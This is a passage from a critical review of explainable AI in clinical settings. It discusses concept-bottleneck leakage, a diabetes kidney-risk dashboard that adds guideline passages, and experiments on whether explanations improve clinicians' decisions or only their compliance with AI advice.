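*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a test in which researchers train a model on only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They then show it all the other digits and train a classifier to tell odd from even using only the model's values for those two concepts. Since none of these digits is a 4 or a 5, values that represented only the two concepts would not help the classifier, so any accuracy above 50 per cent is due to leakage.

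For a working model, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares its accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

$$\Lambda=\max\bigl(\text{ACC}_f-\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\,0\bigr).$$

If the true concepts allow at most 85 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 90, the leakage is 5 points. Measuring zero leakage is less informative, because a model that leaks may still score below 85 per cent by making other mistakes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* therefore starts with the concepts least related to the answer, where leaked information should be easy to detect, and adds the others step by step.

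Rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part is only a partial remedy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised restriction on information, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found the restriction incomplete, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports less leakage when designers fix in advance which concepts may influence one another and the answer, which requires further domain knowledge.

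Leakage remains unsolved. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of training models on labelled concepts, and also lists unpredictable effects of corrections. Researchers disagree about what counts as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as occurring when the predicted value of concept $i$ reveals more about the answer $Y$ than the true value does, or $I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. It also counts a *bypass*, an open connection that lets the model use the image directly alongside the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* exempts bypasses because the accuracy they add can be legitimate.

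Koh and colleagues dropped eight signs, including cysts, because they were too rare to learn. A bypass around the listed concepts could let the model use cysts anyway, and its designers would at least know that its predictions did not depend only on those concepts. But the bypass might also carry information about spurs, so a radiologist who corrected the model's score for spurs could not be sure that she had removed their influence.

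### Who labels the concepts

Someone must label every concept in the training images. For the knee X-rays, two radiologists read the overall grade and joint-space narrowing, and a third helped settle certain disagreements, but a single radiologist read the other signs. For the bird photographs, crowdworkers labelled 312 attributes and sometimes disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' labels with the majority label for each species and kept 112 of the attributes. They argue that annotation may still be worth the cost in medicine, because having doctors add a few labels to images they already have to read is cheaper than recruiting new patients.

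Developers now also use general-purpose AI to choose and label the concepts. A language model can generate concepts for a diagnosis, and a model trained on captioned images can detect which of them appear in each picture. Developers can then build bottleneck models without expert labels, but the domain knowledge comes from another model instead of a radiologist, and somebody has to check that model. Leakage is a separate problem that can occur even when the concepts are accurate.

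Overall accuracy would be a poor check on such labels for rare signs, where cheap labels would be especially useful. Cysts, for example, were absent from at least 95 per cent of the knee X-rays used for training, so a model that labelled every image "no cysts" would be right about at least 95 per cent of them. A radiologist would therefore need to review a sample chosen to include patients who have cysts.

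## A diabetes risk dashboard that adds clinical guidelines

*Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, describes a dashboard for doctors seeing a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. It estimates the patient's risk of developing chronic kidney disease, a common complication, within a year. It also lists the parts of the patient's record that influenced the estimate, and adds passages from the 2021 guidelines of the American Diabetes Association (ADA). Unlike concept bottleneck models, which build medical terms into the network, the dashboard leaves the network unchanged and puts medical text beside its output.

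The group had primary-care physicians in mind, especially those with few years of experience. Its examples of questions clinicians ask about a prediction include what treatment to suggest, what other conditions the patient has, and "Why are you telling me that this risk is important?" None is about how the model works. Guidelines are a sensible place to look for answers to these questions, but they contain nothing about this model.

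### From insurance records to 66.35 per cent

The group started with insurance claims and health records from 2013 to 2017 for more than 5 million commercially insured people. It selected people first diagnosed with type 2 diabetes between the ages of 19 and 64, and trained models to predict who would be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease in the following year. The inputs were age group, sex and past diagnoses. They did not include laboratory results, so the models could not use measurements of kidney function or A1C, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over several months.

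The table compares the four models. Precision is the share of flagged patients who went on to receive the diagnosis. Recall is the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the model had flagged. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a diagnosis, 0 for none), so lower is better.

| Model | Precision | Recall | AUC | Brier score |
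|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.333 | 0.023 | 0.582 | 0.127 |
| Simple neural network | 0.139 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.621 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.242 | 0.442 | 0.678 | 0.208 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.240 | 0.605 | 0.677 | 0.220 |

Chari and colleagues chose the simple neural network because they wanted to miss as few future cases as possible, although the recurrent networks, which read the patient's history in order, did better overall. Lower Brier scores are better, but they counted the network's high score as an advantage that makes its output more natural to interpret. Giving every patient a risk of 50 per cent would produce a score of 0.25. The network's score of 0.621 means that its estimates were on the wrong side of 50 per cent for about half the patients or more.

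The published screenshot of the dashboard shows a patient with an estimated risk of 66.35 per cent, under the label "High Risk". The true risk is probably much lower, because only 14 per cent of the patients the network flagged received the diagnosis within the year. A doctor would naturally read the figure as a two-in-three chance.

### Three kinds of context for one patient

The dashboard puts the patient, the prediction and the explanation of the prediction in context, and uses different sources for each.

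The dashboard summarises the patient's record and connects it to recommended treatment. The paper omits individual values for privacy, but it shows what the dashboard would add for someone with an A1C above 10 per cent. The ADA advises doctors to consider starting insulin early at such levels. This advice is useful, but it is unrelated to the 66.35 per cent, because the network's inputs did not include A1C.

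The dashboard displays average risks to compare with the prediction, such as the average among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. This context could do harm. If the average were 20 per cent (an invented figure), a doctor would conclude that this patient's risk is more than three times as high. But the average would be an observed rate, and the network's estimates run far above the observed rates.

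The explanation is a list of influential diagnoses, computed with SHAP, the software for Shapley values. For this patient, the list includes essential hypertension, the ordinary form of high blood pressure. The doctor can select the question "What can be done for patients with Essential hypertension?" and read a passage from the guidelines and its source. The passage advises doctors to consider the patient's risk of heart disease, stage of kidney disease and other factors when they choose drugs and set targets for blood sugar, blood pressure and blood fats. It does not specify a treatment for hypertension or explain how hypertension affects the kidneys. The same guidelines contain a better passage, which the paper prints elsewhere as a sample answer. It recommends that doctor and patient set a blood pressure target together, considering cardiovascular risk, side effects and the patient's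 preferences.

*Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier prototype that labelled each answer with its source. Its example questions are ones a doctor might ask about another patient, whose estimated risk was 83 per cent. When the question is why the model rates her as high-risk, the answer lists only the influential inputs and is labelled "Algorithmic". When the question is whether a certain class of diabetes drugs would suit her, the answer is labelled "Guidelines". It states that these drugs do not affect cardiovascular events and that they slow diabetic kidney disease, and concludes that she is likely to tolerate them. That conclusion does not follow, since a drug can protect the kidneys and still have side effects that make a patient stop taking it. Because the whole answer has a single label, a doctor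 cannot tell from the label which parts the ADA wrote and which the software added.

### Finding the right passage

The software extracted 2,379 sentences from the 16 chapters of the guidelines. It covered 175 questions about 20 patients, generating most of them by inserting details from a patient's record into fixed templates. They were of five types:

- a summary of the patient's diabetes
- a comparison of the patient's risk with the population's
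- what to do about a diagnosis that influenced the estimate
- what the guidelines recommend about a drug
- what to do about a laboratory value

The first two types require only looking up stored values, so the group did not score them. For the others, it compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with four variants that had further training on scientific, biomedical or clinical text. These models pick out the passage most likely to contain an answer rather than writing one.

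BERT sometimes picked passages on unrelated subjects, such as a sentence about dementia for a question about an abdominal hernia. The group therefore added two medical resources. MetaMap recognises medical terms and labels them by type, such as disease or drug, so the software can discard passages about the wrong type of thing. SNOMED CT arranges diseases in a tree, so the software can count the steps between the disease in the question and the one in a passage. It can then keep a passage about respiratory diseases in general for a question about asthma, and discard one about a disease on a distant branch.

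The table shows the effect for the two best models. Mean average precision (MAP) is higher when a model ranks relevant passages nearer the top of its list, and a perfect score is 1. Recall is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first ten.

| Questions | Model | Precision of first passage | MAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 about diseases | BERT | 0.468 | 0.390 | 0.241 |
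| | BERT with medical knowledge | 0.467 | 0.438 | 0.186 |
| | SciBERT | 0.461 | 0.364 | 0.354 |
| | SciBERT with medical knowledge | 0.473 | 0.375 | 0.405 |
| 6 about drugs | BERT | 0.910 | 0.757 | 0.206 |
| | BERT with medical knowledge | 0.900 | 0.821 | 0.213 |
| | SciBERT | 0.947 | 0.772 | 0.228 |
| | SciBERT with medical knowledge | 0.912 | 0.794 | 0.232 |

Adding medical knowledge improved the lists of passages but hardly changed the precision of the first passage, which a busy doctor is most likely to read. For disease questions, that precision stayed at about 0.47. It was much higher for drug questions, perhaps because the guidelines refer to drugs by name, but there were only six such questions. No share of six questions equals 0.91, so the scoring must have involved partial credit or averaging.

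Further training on medical text did not help much either. Ordinary BERT had a higher MAP on disease questions than all four specialised variants.

The group tested a separate component for laboratory values, which checks whether a passage applies to the patient's result. For example, it has to recognise that advice for an A1C above 10 does not apply to a patient with an A1C of 8. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.78 over 18 comparisons, although its breakdown by type of comparison adds up to 15 correct, or 0.83. In every error, the component accepted a passage that did not apply. This is more dangerous than rejecting one that does, because a doctor may notice that advice is missing but has less reason to question advice that appears on the screen.

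To score the disease questions, the first author marked the right answers in the guidelines, and a medical expert on the team checked some of them. Results were worse on the 12 questions whose answers the expert had checked. The precision of BERT's first passage was 0.363, and adding medical knowledge reduced it to 0.296. The best model reached 0.440. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a doctor could not rely on the first passage.

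All these figures come from models that are very small by 2026 standards, and a current language model would probably find better passages. But it could not make up for gaps in the guidelines. About two-thirds of the guidelines' disease coverage concerns endocrine, nutritional and metabolic disorders, the group that includes diabetes, while the patients had many other conditions.

### What four clinicians asked

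Chari and colleagues showed the dashboard to four clinicians in separate sessions. An algorithm had picked 20 patients to represent the variety within the high-risk group, and each clinician saw three of these, chosen at random. The clinicians imagined they were preparing to meet a new patient and thought aloud while the researchers operated the dashboard. Three of the researchers then grouped the comments in the transcripts into four themes with twelve sub-themes.

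All four clinicians thought it useful to connect the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. Most wanted the dashboard to highlight factors they could act on, rather than age. They asked whether any proposed drugs would be unsafe for the patient and whether any current drugs could harm the kidneys. They also wanted to see laboratory results, including the kidneys' estimated filtration rate.

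Some questions were about the list of influential diagnoses. One clinician asked, "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD [chronic kidney disease] risk?" Others asked about respiratory disorders, and about what haemorrhoids have to do with the circulatory system, where the dashboard had listed them. One was pleased to learn of a connection between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in patients with diabetes. A clinician also asked how coeliac disease, mentioned in a retrieved passage, affects the kidneys. So someone had learned a medical fact from the passage, but not how it related to the risk on the screen.

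The group counted six of the twelve sub-themes as ones its sources could address. The other six included highlighting the factors a doctor can change and suggesting specific ways to reduce the kidney risk, which doctors probably need most when making a decision. The sessions took place halfway through development, and the group used them to improve the dashboard.

A panel of four clinicians can reveal what the dashboard is missing, but it is too small to estimate how common a reaction is. If even one clinician asks for the filtration rate, the designers have learned something useful, however many others would ask for it. But if a quarter of primary-care physicians found the passages distracting, a random panel of four would include none of them about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

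The sessions also had no comparison group that worked without the passages, and they did not measure decisions. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the explanations improve clinicians' confidence in using such systems. Controlled tests of clinicians' decisions are a better source on this point. The people who interpreted the transcripts had also helped build the dashboard, though they quoted several comments that count against it, such as the one about the skull fracture.

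### A formal vocabulary for explanations

The dashboard combines several kinds of explanation from several sources. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Chari (2024), presents the Explanation Ontology as a way to keep track of them. In computer science, an *ontology* is a vocabulary of categories and relations precise enough for a program to draw inferences from it. The Explanation Ontology describes an explanation by its links to the user, the system and the interface. The user group includes the question, the user's characteristics and the situation. The system group includes the recommendation, the method that produced it, and the data and knowledge behind it. The interface group includes the explanation's purpose and the form in which it appears.

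The ontology distinguishes fifteen types of explanation and states sufficient conditions for each. A contrastive explanation, for instance, needs a recommendation, the facts that led to it, an alternative recommendation, and the facts that would have led to the alternative. A case-based explanation needs at least one similar earlier case. If the description of an explanation meets the conditions for a type, a program can classify the explanation automatically. A designer can also choose a type and look up which methods and sources it requires.

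This puts part of van Fraassen's account into a form a program can use. A contrastive explanation has to specify its contrast, and the type roughly indicates the relevance relation. For the patient with hypertension, a description could link the doctor's question to the estimate of 66.35 per cent, the SHAP list, the retrieved passage and the chapter it came from. An auditor could then tell which parts of the screen came from the network and which from the ADA.

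The conditions only check that the necessary parts are present, so the description of the hypertension passage would be just as complete if the passage had been about dementia. It is also somewhat unclear which type of explanation the guideline passages are. Chari treats them as contextual explanations, but defines this type as information beyond the explicit inputs and output, such as facts about the user or the situation, "that affected the computation". The guidelines did not affect the network's computation, so they would fit better under scientific explanations, which give evidence from the literature.

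### Learning which explanation an expert would give

Retrieval searches existing text for an explanation. Two other methods start with explanations that people have written or selected, and predict which of them belongs to a new case.

*Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) uses case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding similar old ones. One test used an artificial data set of loan applications with three inputs: job stability, credit score and the ratio of debt payments to income. A neural network learned to accept or reject the applications. The researchers wrote 15 explanations from their own knowledge and online sources, such as "despite no job, credit score is excellent then accept", and assigned one to each application. For each application, their program found the most similar other application and predicted that application's explanation.

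The program chose the right explanation in 53.57 per cent of cases when it had only the three inputs and the network's decision to compare. Weber and colleagues then devised 29 more features, and they describe the five that helped. One marks applicants whom the network accepted despite a very high debt ratio. With all five, accuracy rose to 66.07 per cent. The paper gives the number of applications as 54, but the percentages fit only 56, so the improvement is seven applications.

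Weber and colleagues call their improvements modest, and the improvements are also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the features by their accuracy on the same applications they used to measure the improvements, so accuracy on new applications would probably be lower. Only one of the five features improved on the baseline when added alone. All five are combinations of the original inputs and the decision, so the test does not show that information from outside the model was necessary. In a similar test with images of dogs and other subjects, accuracy rose from 24 to 32.5 per cent after the researchers added each image's similarity to a typical frog, although there were no frogs in the data. A feature can evidently help a program pick the expected explanation even when it is not a reason for the model's decision.

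Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, train the model itself to produce explanations. Each training example consists of an input $x$, the correct label $y$ and an explanation $e$ from someone in the intended audience. The model learns

$$p(y,e\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid y,x),$$

that is, how likely each label is for a given input, and how likely each explanation is for that input and label. The simplest way to do this is to treat every pair of label and explanation as a single label, which works with almost any learning algorithm.

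In a test on noughts and crosses, the label was the next move and the explanation was "Win", "Block", "Threat" or "Empty". A small network chose the right move in 96.53 per cent of positions and got both the move and the reason right in 96.31 per cent. The explanations barely reduced accuracy.

Skin lesions were harder. The researchers used 2,600 photographs of melanomas and two kinds of harmless growth, sorted into 47 groups of similar-looking lesions. The group served as the explanation because a doctor could compare the new lesion with others in it. The best model chose the right group for 45 per cent of the test images, compared with 41 per cent for a model that predicted only the group. The person who sorted the images was not an expert, so even a correct group does not give a dermatologist's reason for a diagnosis.

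### Whether the added text explains the score

The objection to the invented ibuprofen explanation also applies to all these methods. The added text may be true of medicine, or of lending, without being the reason for the output. The network behind the diabetes dashboard was not trained on the guidelines. Its only link to them is the word "hypertension", which the software copies from the SHAP list into a question. The dashboard would show the same passage if hypertension had lowered the estimate, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, or if a different network had reached 66.35 per cent in a different way. XPLAIN's explanations, by contrast, used the same medical facts from which the program had derived its code.

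The question about the skull fracture shows how this could mislead a doctor. There may be no medical connection, and the model, which has an AUC of 0.587, may have picked up a coincidence. If so, the doctor was right to be suspicious. But a system that searches for relevant text is designed to find a connection, and if it returns a passage about fractures in people with diabetes, the doctor may stop being suspicious.

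Chari and colleagues present the guideline passages as an addition to post-hoc explanations, citing research that such explanations alone do not give clinicians enough to act on. They do not claim that the guidelines reveal the network's reasoning, and they warn readers about known criticisms of SHAP. This is a reasonable defence of the dashboard as a reference tool, because a doctor who selects "What can be done for patients with Essential hypertension?" wants an answer about treatment.

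The presentation is harder to defend because the passages appear under the heading "Explanations", next to a list of the factors that influenced the prediction. The paper's definition requires an explanation to cover the knowledge that the system "uses to arrive at conclusions", but this system did not use the guidelines. A heading such as "Guidelines on this patient's conditions" would avoid the problem.

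Weber and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They argue that a classifier can be accurate with much less varied information than people need for an explanation, so some of the explanation has to come from outside the model. They are right, as the missing urine measurement in the hospital example shows. But this justifies adding background information, not attributing a decision to a reason the model may not have used. An applicant who reads "despite no job, credit score is excellent then accept" will take it as the lender's actual reason. In the EU, such a statement would probably not meet the requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" unless someone had checked that the network followed that rule.

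Codella and colleagues state that their method "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model". They define an explanation as information that helps someone verify the output. If a program recommends a square and gives "Block" as its reason, a player can look at the board and see whether the opponent was about to win, without needing to know how the program chose the square.

This is the best of the replies, but it applies only where the reader can check the conclusion independently. A doctor cannot verify a forecast about next year's kidney disease by reading about hypertension. A doctor can compare images of skin lesions, but even that check has limits. Suppose a network classifies a melanoma as harmless because a coloured calibration chart is beside it. A model that also predicts explanations could then assign the melanoma to a group of harmless growths, some of which look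 much like it. The doctor would catch the mistake only if she could already tell the melanoma from those growths herself.

Newer language models make the problem more pressing because they can generate text. BERT could only select passages, so a doctor at least knew that the ADA had written every sentence. A newer model can add that the patient's hypertension raised her estimate *because* it damages the small vessels of the kidney. Neither the guidelines nor the SHAP list supports that claim about the network.

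Chari's thesis includes a more careful design called MetaExplainer. One language model identifies the type of explanation a question needs, the software runs a method for producing that type, and a language model puts the result into words. The explanation is therefore based on an analysis of the model or its data, not just on the name of a diagnosis. Someone still has to check the medical statements and the statements about the model separately.

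Researchers could measure how much the link to the model contributes by giving some clinicians guideline passages about the diagnoses that most influenced the estimate, and others passages about diagnoses picked at random from the same patient's record. If both groups found the passages equally useful and made equally good decisions, the benefit would come from having the guidelines at hand, and the dashboard could offer them without presenting them as an explanation of the score.

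## Experiments on how clinicians use explanations

The four clinicians who tried the diabetes dashboard made no decisions with it. Several groups have run experiments that do record the decisions of doctors, nurses and other health workers, with and without explanations. Many of these experiments measured whether an explanation makes people follow the AI system's advice more closely, which is good only if the advice is right.

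### How far people move towards advice

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked health workers to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future. Each participant read the patient's past diagnoses, estimated the chance as a percentage, saw a program's prediction and then gave a final estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with the prediction and an explanation, in random order.

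The prediction came from Doctor AI, a neural network that forecasts diagnoses from earlier ones. Doctor XAI, an explanation method, used medical knowledge to identify the diagnoses that influenced the prediction. It coloured those diagnoses blue, added in yellow any missing diagnoses that would have changed the prediction, and summarised both in writing.

The main measure was the *weight of advice*:

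$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose a nurse first estimates the risk at 40 per cent, the program's advice is 100, and she changes her estimate to 58. She has moved 18 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 18/60, or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean that she kept her first estimate, and 1 that she adopted the program's. Panigutti and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so a nurse who lowered her estimate from 40 to 22 after seeing the advice would also have scored 0.3.

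The analysis included 28 people, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). At least half the participants therefore did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. But the explanation did not significantly affect how much they said they trusted the system or how much their confidence changed after the advice.

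The weight of advice does not measure whether people should have changed their estimates. The nurse's change from 40 to 58 gives a weight of 0.3 whether or not her patient has a heart attack, but it took her closer to the truth only if the patient has one. Panigutti and colleagues used only patients whose heart attacks the program had correctly predicted, so the advice was always 100 and always right. They acknowledge that the effect of wrong advice still needs testing, and that their result may reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

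The right weight depends on how accurate the program is. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of patients who will have a heart attack and 20 per cent of those who won't, and that its errors are unrelated to the nurse's. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, a flag should raise her estimate from 40 to about 73 per cent, which is a weight of 0.55. If the program flags 60 per cent of those who won't have a heart attack, instead of 20, her estimate should rise only to 47 per cent, a weight of 0.12. A weight of 0.31 would be too low for the first program and too high for the second.

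The experiment also cannot show that the medical knowledge in the explanation made the difference, because no participant saw an explanation without it. A plain list of influential diagnoses might have worked just as well.

### Heat maps for a biased model

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

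Each clinician assessed nine cases. MDedge reports that the first two had no AI prediction, the next six did, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these models gave every patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive explanations with the predictions, and 231 to receive predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the prediction depended on.

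Without AI, the clinicians made 73 per cent of their diagnoses correctly. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point loss comes from McKnight's Senior Living. Healthcare Dive reports that the difference between the two losses was 2.3 points, presumably calculated before rounding, and was not statistically significant. With the biased model, clinicians got about 62% of diagnoses right without the heat map and 64% with it, so they would have done better with no AI. On these figures, a model shown without heat maps would reduce overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions were like the biased ones.

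For patients over 80, the heat maps could highlight areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to whether someone has pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

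This suggests that the explanations lacked context, but doesn't prove it. Some clinicians may have understood the map and still given too much weight to the model's score, and others may have looked at the map only briefly. A further experiment could test this by giving some clinicians a sentence such as "This score is high mainly because the bones look like those of an elderly person; the lungs contributed little." Jabbour and colleagues could have written that sentence truthfully because they had created the bias themselves. In a hospital, somebody would first have to discover the bias, as researchers did with the coloured patches in skin photographs.

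Guideline passages like those in the diabetes dashboard could have made things worse, because true statements about the danger of pneumonia in old age would make the biased prediction look more reasonable.

### Explanations that people like

Clinicians consistently say they want explanations. The nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* rated explanations as important before seeing any and as slightly more important afterwards, although the increase was not significant. But clinicians' approval of a particular explanation is weak evidence that it will improve their decisions.

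In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease discussed SHAP charts. Many liked the charts, and many felt the charts matched their experience. One was pleased that the most influential blood test was the one they would have guessed. Another did not know what a SHAP value was. Some asked for normal ranges to be marked, which shows designers what domain knowledge the charts lack. Agreement with experience is harder to interpret, because it makes an explanation plausible whether or not the prediction is right.

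*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system in which a language model turns SHAP values for a heartbeat into a written report. Eleven of twelve cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls these ratings a strong validation of its approach, but it also describes the survey as formative rather than as clinical validation. The cardiologists only rated statements about the reports, so the survey could not show whether increased trust would lead them to accept a wrong prediction.

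In other studies, explanations have not even increased approval. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's recommendation did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Panigutti and colleagues' participants mostly found the explanation unsatisfying, and one doctor complained that it put too much on the screen and slowed the decision. Participants still moved further towards the advice when it came with the explanation, so an explanation can influence people who don't think much of it.

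Even an explanation with no content may lead people to rely too much on an AI system. Panigutti and colleagues cite *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*, by Eiband and colleagues (2019), among studies suggesting that explanations can increase overreliance. A "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. An experiment that only compares an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of being given a reason.

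A better test compares real explanations with wrong ones. If the wrong ones help clinicians as much, the content of the explanations isn't what helps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test with wrong explanations, using a program that recommends insulin doses. The program's explanations list its inputs and how much each contributed to the dose. The researchers shuffled these pairings and had experts remove any that might be medically plausible. Clinicians then chose doses in ten cases, first unaided, then with the program's dose, and finally with the dose and a shuffled explanation. Nobody told them that the explanations were faulty.

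The researchers scored the benefit by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. Reporting the two separately would be better, because a faulty explanation might increase confidence without changing the dose.

High compliance with a model's advice can also be a sign of overreliance. In a thesis, Orlowska studied clinicians who had to decide whether to admit patients with COVID-19 or send them home. They followed the model in 86 per cent of cases, although only 50 per cent of its predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same decisions, the clinicians must have followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong predictions, or 72 per cent. The explanations may not have caused this overreliance, since the clinicians might have followed the predictions just as often without them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, from the same project, involved ten clinicians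 and warns against generalising from them.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Even an increase in accuracy may come only from doctors following the program's advice more often. In an invented example, a doctor has to choose between two treatments in each of 100 cases. The program recommends the right one in 80 cases and the wrong one in 20. Whenever she rejects its advice, she chooses the other treatment.

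| Explanation (invented) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 72 |
| Persuasive text | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Informative text | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |

The persuasive text makes her accept nearly all the advice, including twice as much wrong advice, but her accuracy still goes up because most of the advice is right. A researcher who measured only how often she followed the program would prefer this text to the informative one. The columns for right and wrong advice together show whether she relies on the program appropriately.

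Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by a language model in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, in their own words, from a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received text from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

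| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Agreement with right diagnoses | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was right or wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone (P = 0.040).

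The ranked list was the format closest to the way doctors normally work, since they are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, but it did worst. Radiologists who received it agreed with most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering what might be missing.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, which may be true in comparison with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis agreed with wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning did better than them mainly when the diagnosis was right. That group also agreed with a right diagnosis in 94 per cent of cases when the reasoning behind it was wrong, compared with 91 per cent when the reasoning was right. If they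 had been checking the reasoning closely, its errors should have stopped some of them from agreeing. They may have recognised the diagnosis as soon as they read it, but in that case the reasoning was not what helped them.

Part of the advantage comes from GPT-4's own accuracy. It got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone, a difference that could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the reasoning group still did better than the others. When they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, clinicians' accuracy was 90 per cent with the diagnosis alone, 96 with the list and 94 with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this second check excludes cases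 where the model's help mattered more.

GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. In such an experiment, a format can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the model more often. As models improve, this will become more common, and their errors will be harder to study because there will be fewer of them.

The agreement figures are also weak evidence of GPT-4's influence because the radiologists did not give a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's. Someone who agreed with it might have reached the same diagnosis unaided. Panigutti and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants for an estimate before showing them the AI's.

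Explanations can also help people judge how certain to be. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This could matter because a physician who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

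An explanation that makes clinicians more confident does not necessarily help them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, more confident but did not increase their trust in the model or their reliance on it. Some sonographers performed worse with explanations than without them.

### Telling judgement from compliance

These experiments show that an explanation built with medical knowledge can move people closer to correct advice, and that radiologists can do better with a language model's reasoning than with no AI. The evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong is much weaker. The heat maps did not significantly help clinicians resist a biased model, and radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses about as well without any reasoning. The experiments also do not separate the effect of clinical context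 from the effect of having more text to read.

A trial could do this by giving clinicians the same predictions in one of five ways:

1. the prediction alone;
2. the prediction and a feature attribution;
3. both of these, with clinical text about the inputs that influenced the prediction;
4. both of these, with equally long and accurate clinical text about other items in the patient's record, as in the comparison proposed for the diabetes dashboard;
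5. the clinical text from the third group, without the prediction or attribution.

Some of the predictions would have to be wrong, and for more than one reason. In some cases, a well-informed reader should be able to detect the fault from the explanation, as with the bones in the X-rays. In others, the explanation should look normal, because explanations in real use will not expose every error. The clinicians should not know how many errors to expect.

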